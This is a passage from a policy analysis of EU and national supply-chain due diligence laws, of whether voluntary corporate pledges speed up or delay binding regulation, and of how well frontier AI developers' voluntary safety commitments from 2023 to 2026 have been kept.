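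Individual multinationals increasingly favoured a binding duty, but most industry associations preferred the options that were hardest to enforce. Even the multinationals disagreed about who should enforce the duty and whether victims should be able to sue.

Smit and colleagues expected the extra costs, as a share of revenue, to be low compared with the average tariff on imports into the EU. They based this on companies' guesses about how many working days it would take to comply with a law that had not yet been written. Still, the study gave the Commission a case for legislating. Justice Commissioner Didier Reynders presented the study in April 2020 and promised a law (Smit and Bright, 2020, *Human Rights and Environmental Due Diligence as a Standard of Care*).

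### How the directive almost failed

The Commission's proposal of February 2022 covered companies with more than 500 employees and €150 million in turnover. In high-risk sectors such as textiles and farming, the thresholds were 250 employees and €40 million. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023, but early the next year it failed to win the required majority of governments, which must together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany already had a similar law but withheld its support because the liberal FDP, then part of its governing coalition, objected.

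Belgium, which was chairing the governments' talks, then looked for changes that would win over the doubtful governments. The final text raised the thresholds to 1,000 employees and €450 million and dropped the lower thresholds for high-risk sectors. Campaign groups estimated that it would cover about 5,500 companies.

Despite these concessions, the CSDDD had all four features of binding law. It required every member state to provide both a right to sue, as in France, and a regulator, as in Germany. Because it was a directive, member states first had to write it into their own laws, and companies would not have to comply until 2027. This delay gave opponents time to reopen the question.

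### What Omnibus I changed

Omnibus I, officially the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), rewrote much of the European Union's *Directive on corporate sustainability due diligence* (2024).

| | As adopted in 2024 | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
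| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in turnover within the EU | More than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover; countries could go higher | 3% of worldwide turnover in every country |
| Civil liability | Every country had to make companies liable for damage caused by a breach | Each country decides, but must guarantee full compensation where a company is liable |
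| Climate plans | Companies had to adopt and carry out a plan compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C | No duty |
| Checking whether measures work | At least every year | At least every five years |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 to July 2029 | July 2029 |

Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I*, a law firm's comparison of the old and new rules, suggests that the higher thresholds may release 70% of the companies covered. If the campaigners' estimate was right, about 1,650 remain. These companies would have had to comply first under the 2024 text, which started with those above 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. The Omnibus I law gave them two more years.

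The change to civil liability matters most to people who have been harmed. Suppose a factory collapses because a European clothing brand neglected its duty. The 2024 text would have required every EU country to let the injured workers sue the brand, though to win they would have had to prove that its negligence caused their injuries. Now they can sue for the breach only where national law allows it.

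Omnibus I also removed two provisions meant to help such claimants. One let unions and campaign groups bring cases on their behalf. The other applied the liability rules even where foreign law would normally govern the case. The KiK claimants lost in Germany because foreign law governed theirs. EU countries may still include both provisions in their national laws.

The EU kept the duty to act in a milder form. A company first looks for risky areas, using information it can reasonably get without questioning its suppliers, and then examines the areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It may ask a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it needs the information and cannot reasonably get it elsewhere. A brand could still ask for an engineer's report on a dangerous factory, but it could not routinely send every supplier a long questionnaire.

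Legislators decided against a deeper cut to this duty. According to slides from JPX (2025), the Japanese stock exchange group, the draft before the European Parliament in October 2025 would have limited due diligence mostly to direct business partners, much like the German law. The final text lets companies put direct partners first only when the risks are otherwise equal.

One of the cuts may help workers. In the 2024 text, a company that could not get a supplier to stop serious harm had to end the relationship as a last resort. Omnibus I requires the company only to suspend the relationship, and to keep working with the supplier where possible. This is a sensible correction, since some German importers appear to have left risky countries ahead of Germany's own due diligence law.

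### Who pushed for the cuts?

The EU's official reason for the cutback was competitiveness. The preamble to Omnibus I cites *The future of European competitiveness*, a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, which called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". The preamble also argues that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers and the most money to spend on due diligence.

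Another argument was that the directive would burden small suppliers. They fall outside it, but large customers may pass their duties down through contracts and requests for information. Medef had made the same objection in France. The objection is reasonable, since a small factory with twenty European customers might have to answer twenty different questionnaires about the same building.

The 2024 European elections also changed the politics, because the conservative European People's Party could now win votes with the parties to its right. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, an investigation by a German broadcaster, reports that the party passed the cuts with support from right-wing and far-right groups. Germany's CDU, which belongs to the European People's Party, had lobbied in Europe for much weaker rules, according to van Rinsum (2026) in *Reformpaket der Koalition*. Many companies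 and trade groups pressed for an end to EU-wide liability, as Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026) notes. Multinationals had asked the Commission for uniform duties in 2020 but had never agreed on liability, so this pressure did not contradict their earlier position.

The United States also put pressure on the EU. In a joint trade statement of 21 August 2025, reproduced in JPX's slides, the EU promised to ensure that the CSDDD would not put "undue restrictions on transatlantic trade". It undertook to propose changes to the rules on civil liability and climate plans, and Omnibus I later removed both sets of rules.

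The timing suggests that American pressure reinforced the cuts but did not start them. The Commission had proposed deleting EU-wide liability in February 2025, six months before the statement. The pressure may have mattered more for climate plans, which the Commission had proposed weakening but not deleting. Legislators deleted them after the statement, but the new majority in Parliament might have done so anyway.

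Omnibus I did not satisfy American business groups. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (2026) warned of a threat to the American economy and "United States sovereignty". An American company with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover must still comply, and a European regulator could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Foreign companies already have to follow EU rules on the products they sell in the EU, but due diligence also concerns how they treat people outside it.

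### The case for keeping the directive

Defenders of the 2024 text can point out that no company had ever had to comply with it, so nobody knew what it would cost. The Commission's own study had projected modest costs and no significant harm to competition within the EU or to exporters. Researchers had also found no loss of profit among French companies under a similar duty. Neither finding is conclusive, but those who wanted the cuts had no better evidence that the directive would damage European companies.

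The argument about small suppliers supports only part of Omnibus I. The new limits on requests for information protect small suppliers directly. Exempting a customer with 3,000 employees also relieves its suppliers, but it frees the customer from having to check them for forced labour or unsafe factories. Some people told Smit and colleagues that a company's size is a poor guide to how much harm it might be involved in, because many supply-chain risks come from smaller companies.

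The cuts also weaken the case for having an EU law. Companies wanted one set of rules, and Omnibus I makes the basic steps of due diligence more uniform by stopping countries from adding stricter versions. But it leaves liability to 27 national systems, so a company could owe compensation in one country and nothing in another for the same failure. In *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, Rühl (2026) urges member states to create civil liability anyway and to make sure that victims can pursue it in European courts.

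*Align, Yes, But Also Enforce* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) argues that where governments cannot or will not protect basic rights, enforcement in Europe is often workers' best hope of decent conditions. This is a strong argument for some legal duty, provided that the duty helps workers in practice.

Cutting back the rules may also weaken Europe's influence. Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand are negotiating trade deals with the EU while adopting forced-labour bans and due diligence laws. *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026) argues that the EU should use such deals to spread its standards. It also warns that new Chinese rules restrict the supply-chain information European companies need. These restrictions may be harder to overcome than anything in Omnibus I, because a company cannot examine a factory if the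 staff are not allowed to answer its questions.

### How Germany weakened its own law

In April 2025 the CDU, its Bavarian sister party the CSU and the SPD agreed to replace Germany's supply chain act with a law based on the EU directive. The CSU's leader, Markus Söder, said the act "is now history". The conservatives, who had campaigned against bureaucracy, had wanted to abolish the act, but the SPD had not.

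He was premature. ZDFheute reports that the coalition agreed on specific changes that September and that parliament debated them in January 2026 but had not voted on them by August. The act, including its duties and fines, remained in force.

Enforcement, however, was weakening. The supply-chain department at BAFA, the regulator, should have 101 posts, but the economics ministry admitted to ZDFheute that only 83 were filled and that 38 of these were for checking companies' supply chains. Two people ran the department's eight units. In an internal letter, the ministry welcomed BAFA's use of the department's staff for other work. The coalition's bill would not justify this even if it passed, because it assumes BAFA will need as many staff as before. Jannika Jahn, a professor of public law at the University of Trier, told ZDFheute that staffing becomes a rule-of-law problem once the state can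 no longer ensure that it carries out a statute.

In July 2026 Germany's coalition decided to copy the EU's rules without adding to them, and planned to do so that autumn. Van Rinsum reports that the SPD had failed to get what it wanted and that only about 150 companies would still have a due diligence duty. Germany's voluntary target of 2016 had covered 7,396 companies, so the binding law would cover about 2% as many.

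The 2024 directive might have prevented Germany from cutting its own due diligence law, because it was not supposed to be a reason for lowering existing protection. But Omnibus I added an exception that lets countries adjust their due diligence laws to match the directive, "in particular their scope". Potier had hoped that a French law would push Europe to act. It did, but the European rule then gave Germany a justification for its cuts.

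### National laws still to come

Every member state has until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and how much of it works in practice will depend on the details of those laws. Luxembourg, for example, has no specific rules on civil liability for due diligence failures, according to Tageblatt's *Gutachten warnt vor Rechtsvakuum bei Unternehmenshaftung in Luxemburg* (2026). woxx's *Il faut assurer l’effectivité de la directive* (2026) reports that a law firm's analysis found the country's existing law is not enough to guarantee liability. Luxembourg's human rights commission and a coalition of campaigners therefore warned the government against doing the minimum.

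Campaign groups elsewhere have also turned to national governments. Anti-Slavery International's *Transposition Guide* offers advice on writing strong laws, as does *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU*, by the environmental lawyers Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues (2026). The latter devotes chapters to the independence, resources and powers of regulators, and BAFA's experience shows why these need attention.

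The Commission must publish general guidelines for companies by July 2027. These could matter a good deal, because the directive requires "appropriate measures" and leaves much to judgment. Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026) describes the group's July submission to the Commission.

### Which features were easiest to remove?

Omnibus I kept three of the four features of binding law for the largest companies: they must still act, they must still disclose, and regulators can still fine them. The deepest cuts were to the number of companies covered, EU-wide civil liability and climate plan requirements.

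Legislators could easily cut the number of companies covered because they only had to change two thresholds. They had already done this in 2024 to rescue the directive, and Germany had also reached its compromise by moving a threshold. A government can raise a threshold and still claim to support the principle. The companies it exempts have reason to be grateful, while most of the workers who lose protection live abroad and cannot vote in Europe.

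Civil liability had been contested from the start, as it had been in France and Germany. Companies that accepted a regulator often resisted lawsuits, because their cost is harder to predict than that of a capped fine. The EU could also say that by removing civil liability it was leaving the matter to member states, so nobody had to argue that victims deserved no compensation.

Climate plans were easy to separate from the rest of the law. The UN Guiding Principles do not mention them, and a company can look for forced labour among its suppliers without having a climate plan. Deleting the requirement to have one also looked less drastic because other EU rules still require large companies to report on any climate plans they have.

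The duty to act was harder to remove because it came from a standard that governments had endorsed unanimously, and several countries had already made it law. Removing it would also have returned companies to the differing national laws that had led many of them to ask for an EU rule. Inferring much from a single reversal is risky, particularly one that followed a shift in Parliament's majority.

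Timing also made the cuts easier. In 2025 the directive did not yet apply. Companies were still preparing for it, and no worker had won anything under it. Its opponents wanted to avoid the costs, and there were no beneficiaries yet who could show what they would lose. The French law was in a stronger position by then because courts had begun to enforce it.

Governments can also weaken a provision without removing it from the text. The EU and German texts both kept public enforcement, but the German economics ministry could reduce it by leaving posts empty, without a vote in parliament. A right to sue is harder to weaken this way because the claimant decides whether to bring a case. That may be one reason opponents tried so hard to keep it out of the text.

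## Do voluntary commitments speed up binding law or delay it?

Voluntary commitments can make a binding law easier to pass, but they can also remove the reason for passing one. Due diligence was a voluntary standard before it became law in France, Germany and the EU. But ministers in Paris and Berlin also tried voluntary measures before they legislated, and German business associations cited those measures as a reason to wait. Researchers have tested this second effect more directly than the first, mostly in environmental policy.

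### How a pledge can help a law to pass

A legislature that regulates something new has to decide what companies must do, and a voluntary standard settles much of this in advance. The French campaigners did not have to invent due diligence, because the UN Guiding Principles, which governments had endorsed, already described it.

Pledges also lower the cost of complying with a later law. A company that has already mapped its suppliers and set up a complaints procedure has less to do, and ministers can cite that company as proof that the duty is workable. The company may even want the law, as some in Germany did, so that its rivals have to bear the same costs.

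Finally, a pledge with a number in it can fail in public, as Germany's voluntary target did.

Companies that seek a law to bind their rivals can also end up with a weak one, because they usually want it to require what they already do. In Britain, multinationals campaigned for the reporting duty they already met in California.

### How a pledge can keep a law away

A company that fears a law can try to prevent it by giving the public part of what it wants. The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this strategy in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, consumers must bear the cost of organising before they can get a law passed, so the company improves its conduct just enough that the remaining benefit of a law is no longer worth that cost.

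Suppose a strict factory safety law would cost a clothing company €10 million a year and has a 60% chance of passing. The company can expect to pay €6 million a year on average. A modest safety pledge would cost €2 million and cut the chance of a law to 20%. If the law passes anyway, the €2 million counts towards the cost of complying. With the pledge, the company can expect to pay:

0.2 × €10 million + 0.8 × €2 million = €3.6 million

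The pledge saves the company €2.4 million a year on average, so it is worth making even if its managers don't care about factory safety.

Workers may be worse off with the pledge. If the law would prevent 100 injuries a year and the pledge alone would prevent 30, workers can expect 0.6 × 100 = 60 fewer injuries a year without the pledge and 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44 fewer with it. The pledge alone would have to prevent at least 50 to leave them no worse off. That is possible if the company starts with cheap and effective measures, such as unlocking fire exits, but the company's calculation does not require the pledge to prevent that many.

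If the law had only a 10% chance of passing, its expected cost to the company would be €1 million, less than the cost of the pledge, so the company would have no reason to make the pledge just to avoid the law. Companies make pledges for this reason when a law has a real chance of passing, which is also when workers have the most to lose from a delay.

Maxwell and his colleagues found some support for their model in American pollution data. Companies cut toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, the economists' measure of the threat of regulation. They also showed that under some conditions both sides gain because they avoid the expense of a political fight.

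That defence of pledges is weaker for supply chains. In the model, the people who would benefit from a law also decide whether to fight for it. Most garment workers live outside Europe, so a European company that wants to avoid a law needs to satisfy only voters and campaigners at home, few of whom will ever see the factories where the clothes are made.

Companies also make pledges to calm their customers. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models regulation, self-regulation and boycotts together. In the model, allowing companies to regulate themselves saved administrative costs but also led to delays. Where no regulator was active, companies regulated themselves to prevent or end a boycott. Such a pledge does little to delay a law, because no law was on its way.

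### Do pledges reduce the demand for a law?

Models show that voluntary pledges could delay binding law, but they cannot show whether people respond to pledges in this way. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation.

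Activists and officials reacted like voters, which is surprising because they might be expected to recognise when an offer is modest. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined the programme. This limits the strategy, because each company would rather let its competitors pay to protect the industry's reputation. Getting every company to join is easier in an industry with few companies, such as frontier AI.

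But other experiments, on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, found that a company's announcement can increase support for a law requiring the same practice, depending on a person's political views. The results may differ because a modest programme can look like an acceptable substitute for a much stricter law, while a company that has already changed its practice shows that a law requiring it would be affordable. If so, weak pledges are more likely than strong ones to delay binding law.

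All of these experiments measured attitudes, and a drop in support for a law among survey respondents may not change how parliament votes. The French campaign continued after the trade minister endorsed voluntary due diligence in 2013. Activists elsewhere in Europe did put their effort into voluntary schemes, but according to Evans, they had already given up hope of a law. If that is right, the schemes may not have caused the delay.

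### What companies do once the threat has passed

If a pledge prevents a law, the public gets only what the pledge delivers. Héritier and Eckert's *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* examines voluntary environmental agreements in the European plastics and paper industries. The threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once they had prevented the legislation, they carried out their promises under only weak government control, and the two industries performed differently because they faced different market incentives.

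A credible threat of legislation does not always produce even a good pledge. Niclas Meyer examined self-regulation in European intermodal transport, which moves goods in the same container by ship, train and lorry. Companies took the European Commission's threat to legislate very seriously, and public bodies had considerable control over the process, but the threat did not have the predicted effect.

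The chemical industry provides the most detailed evidence on performance. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the following years, American chemical companies learned from their own polling that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in 1989 to improve the industry's conduct and image, and made participation a condition of membership.

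Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Companies chose their own goals and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, tested whether the programme worked. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Between 130 and 160 of these companies were members, but they were large and ran about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every facility with others of its size in the same branch of the industry:

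relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for that size and branch

A positive number meant that a facility was dirtier than its peers. Members started out dirtier than non-members and then improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test could use only the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm.

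The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half and improved faster after 1990 than before, but the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to these companies. Membership could then have shielded poor performers, because it made companies look alike to outsiders and so let a poor performer share the reputation of a good one.

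King and Lenox could discover this only because a law required factories to publish their emissions, and they note that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Without independent data, a voluntary programme can satisfy the public even if it doesn't work.

They contrast Responsible Care with American nuclear operators' accident-prevention programme, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. Its organisers could report a plant to the federal regulator, which once ordered a shutdown. King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. Responsible Care moved in this direction too. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory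 security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Two attempts that fell short

In France, Germany and the EU, a voluntary standard became law. All three had campaigners, sympathetic politicians and evidence of corporate failure. These cases alone can't show that such factors produce laws, because the same factors may also have been present where no law followed.

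Switzerland's responsible business initiative won 50.7% of the vote in 2020 but failed because a constitutional amendment also needs a majority of the cantons. A milder law that parliament had prepared as an alternative took effect instead. It requires large companies to report on sustainability, but limits due diligence to child labour and minerals from conflict areas.

The campaigners responded with a second initiative, and the government drafted a due diligence bill as a counter-proposal. The draft won little support. Südostschweiz's *Gegenvorschlag zur Konzernverantwortung erhält kaum Zuspruch* (2026) reported in July that the liberal FDP and the technology industry's association, Swissmem, rejected it outright. The Centre party supported it in principle but thought it went too far, while the campaigners welcomed its direction but found it too weak. The government's own summary of the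 consultation was more positive because most respondents had agreed that there should be a counter-proposal, though not necessarily this one.

On 25 November 2026 the government sent parliament a weaker version, described in the Bundesrat's *Neues Gesetz für die nachhaltige Unternehmensführung* (2026). The new due diligence duties would apply to 30 to 60 companies. About 110 would have to report, little more than half as many as now. The federal audit regulator would supervise both duties, and penalties would be lower than in the draft. Victims could sue a company but would have to prove that it was at fault, and it would not be liable for damage that its business partners alone had caused. In *Beat Jans krebst zurück*, Hagen (2026) reports criticism from both sides.

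On paper, the Swiss bill has all four features of binding law, but it covers at most 60 companies. The government also promises not to go beyond EU rules, except for its existing rules on child labour, so the cuts in Omnibus I have also reduced how much the Swiss bill can require. Still, a campaign that lost in 2020 has brought a general duty before parliament six years later. A Swiss initiative works somewhat like a legislative trigger, because the government knows a popular vote is coming and has a reason to offer something before it.

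The UN has tried for much longer to bind companies by international rules. From the 1970s it worked on a code of conduct for multinationals, which it abandoned in 1992. Rich countries had insisted that the draft also cover how governments should treat foreign investors. Similar protections for investors became binding through the investment treaties that spread from the late 1980s, while the rules on company conduct did not. Investors had the support of powerful governments. The UN's backing cannot explain the difference, because both sets of rules had been in the same draft.

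In June 2014, three years after endorsing the Guiding Principles, the UN Human Rights Council voted to start negotiating a treaty on business and human rights, a proposal led by Ecuador. The vote was 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, and all the developed countries on the Council were opposed. Negotiators produced a first draft in 2018 and have revised it several times, but the treaty remains unfinished. Even a finished treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, so developing countries cannot bind the home countries of most multinationals by outvoting them.

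Soft law also served as an argument against hard law. The United States opposed the talks partly because it thought they would undermine work on the Guiding Principles. But the Guiding Principles probably did not displace a treaty that would otherwise have passed soon, because the UN had already given up on the Norms in 2005.

### What separated the standards that hardened?

Five conditions recur in the cases where due diligence became a general legal duty:

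1. a standard with official backing that is clear enough to turn into legal duties;
2. public evidence that companies had not met it voluntarily;
3. a promise to legislate, made in advance by people with the power to propose or pass a law;
4. some companies that supported a duty to act;
5. a way around those who wanted to block the law.

| Attempt | Promise made in advance | Main obstacle | Result |
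|---|---|---|---|
| France | Hollande and dozens of deputies | The Senate, which the Assembly overruled | General duty in 2017 |
| Germany | The coalition agreement of 2018 | The economics ministry, which won concessions | General duty in 2021, without new civil liability |
| EU | The justice commissioner in 2020 | Member states, which won higher thresholds | General duty in 2024, cut back in 2026 |
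| Britain | No promise of a duty to act | Companies that preferred reporting | Reporting duty in 2015 |
| Switzerland | None before the 2020 vote | The cantons | Narrow law from 2022, with a broader bill now in parliament |
| UN treaty | A promise to negotiate only | The home countries of most multinationals | Unfinished |

The Guiding Principles and the evidence of poor compliance were available in all six cases, so they cannot explain why only three succeeded, though they may still be necessary. Business support does not explain the difference well either. It strengthened the German law but helped Britain settle for a weak one, so it matters which law the supportive companies want.

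A promise to legislate and a way around opponents fit the results best. The second is close to circular, since a law that passes has by definition got past its opponents. A promise is more useful because observers can see it before the outcome. But politicians tend to promise laws they expect to pass, so a promise may be a sign of good prospects as well as a cause of them.

These cases and the research on industry programmes suggest that a voluntary commitment is most likely to lead to law when an outsider measures compliance and a government has said in advance what it will do if companies fall short. Without these conditions, a modest industry-wide pledge is more likely to delay a law.

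Six cases are very few for a conclusion like this. A condition that has no effect but is present in three of the six has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the three successes exactly, because there are 20 ways to choose three cases from six. A researcher who considers ten such conditions, each independent, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one perfect match (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A researcher could easily think of ten, including a recent disaster, a centre-left government and a well-timed election.

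The six cases were not independent either, since the French law was a precedent for both Germany and the EU. The three successes may therefore stem in good part from a single success in France, which Evans attributes partly to luck.

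## What have frontier AI developers pledged, and have they kept it?

None of the main AI safety pledges came with the combination that worked in Germany: a measured target and a government promise to legislate if companies missed it. Academics and non-profit groups have done most of the checking, and they rely heavily on what companies publish. Their results suggest that developers have kept some promises, neglected others, and worded many too loosely for anyone to tell whether they were kept. Developers have also rewritten their promises, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew one of the most demanding.

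### What the companies promised

| Date | Pledge | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. |
| From September 2023 | The companies' own frontier safety frameworks | Twelve companies by December 2025 |
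| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI |
| June 2026 | Federal review of unreleased models under Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI |
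| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Participants from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others helped develop them |

The Biden administration secured the 2023 commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out all eight. The companies promised to:

1. have their own staff and outsiders probe models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, a practice called red-teaming;
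2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft, including theft by insiders;
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish their models' capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations;
7. research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. support AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

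The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. A company that stayed behind the leaders could therefore sign without the commitments ever applying to its models. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

The companies said they intended to follow the voluntary commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments stayed in place even after President Biden's successor rescinded his executive order on AI, which had been mandatory for some developers.

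At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable. It would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

METR counted only twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, so at least four of the sixteen had missed the deadline and still had none ten months after the summit. The companies had also promised to halt development under certain conditions, but only eight of those twelve frameworks set such conditions.

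Unlike these pledges, the federal review under Executive Order 14409 involves the government before a model is released to the public. But the review is also voluntary, so developers can decline it.

### The "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had proposed and drafted it, according to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the House speaker, at a state dinner the week before. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but did not sign. Both companies had signed earlier pledges in 2023 and at Seoul.

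The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking into systems. The second is an internal team that makes sure those controls work. The third is an external auditor or evaluator that independently assesses whether they work, and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

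This resembles a financial audit, except that a financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules the company did not write. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a weak control could pass if it works as designed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They also quote the accord's only reference to future law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Unlike the German coalition's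 promise, the accord sets no test and commits nobody to legislate, and Trump opposed federal legislation when he signed it.

Critics objected to relying on companies to police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the labs deserved so much trust after recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg defended the accord modestly, calling it a start that the whole industry could agree on.

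The accord had no schedule until 3 December, when the companies agreed on one with the White House's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has undertaken |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan with dates for technical safety controls |
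| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to convene an independent board committee that will check compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than most earlier pledges, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or it doesn't. They are less useful for judging safety, because no deadline applies to the auditors' work and a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards to audit. LaCasse adds in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses a date.

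### Principles from a palace

The Dumfries House Principles are much vaguer. King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, ran confidential talks on the wording and published ten principles on 4 December. They include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable".

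The text under these headings is sometimes more specific. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health or justice. A journalist could check whether a company's product allows this. It is hard to imagine what would breach the principle on prudence, since every developer considers itself prudent.

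It is also unclear who has promised anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes the people from these companies only as contributors to the principles, and says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. In the same announcement, OpenAI's George Osborne "welcomed" the principles. Critics can more easily accuse a company of breaking its word if it signed the text than if its staff only helped to discuss it.

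Thesis9 sees some value in the principles, because campaigners and regulators can quote them against a company whose products contradict them. European campaigners used the UN Guiding Principles this way, but the Guiding Principles told companies in some detail what to do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the new principles but argued that recent cyberattacks show companies cannot keep deciding these matters alone.

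### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether companies had kept the eight commitments by turning them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. For example, the seventh commitment became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company got one point for an indicator only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers scored all sixteen companies using documents published up to the end of 2024.

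The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13% (four points). Apple had signed a year after the first companies, so it had had the least time to comply. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. With three points available to each of the sixteen companies, a 17% average is about 8 points out of 48, all earned by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Together, these five earned just over half of the 15 points available to them.

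A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The study counts only public evidence, and just the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to guard unreleased weights barely applied to them. Rankings of companies' human rights policies have the same weakness.

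High scores should be read with the same caution. The companies that scored best were large developers that publish a lot of research and documentation anyway, and a yes-or-no indicator gives a thorough safety programme the same point as a thin one. Wang and colleagues concede that public information does not show whether the pledge changed what the companies did. They recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it. The White House had not asked for such reports or set up any other way to monitor the commitments.

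### How much do the frameworks promise?

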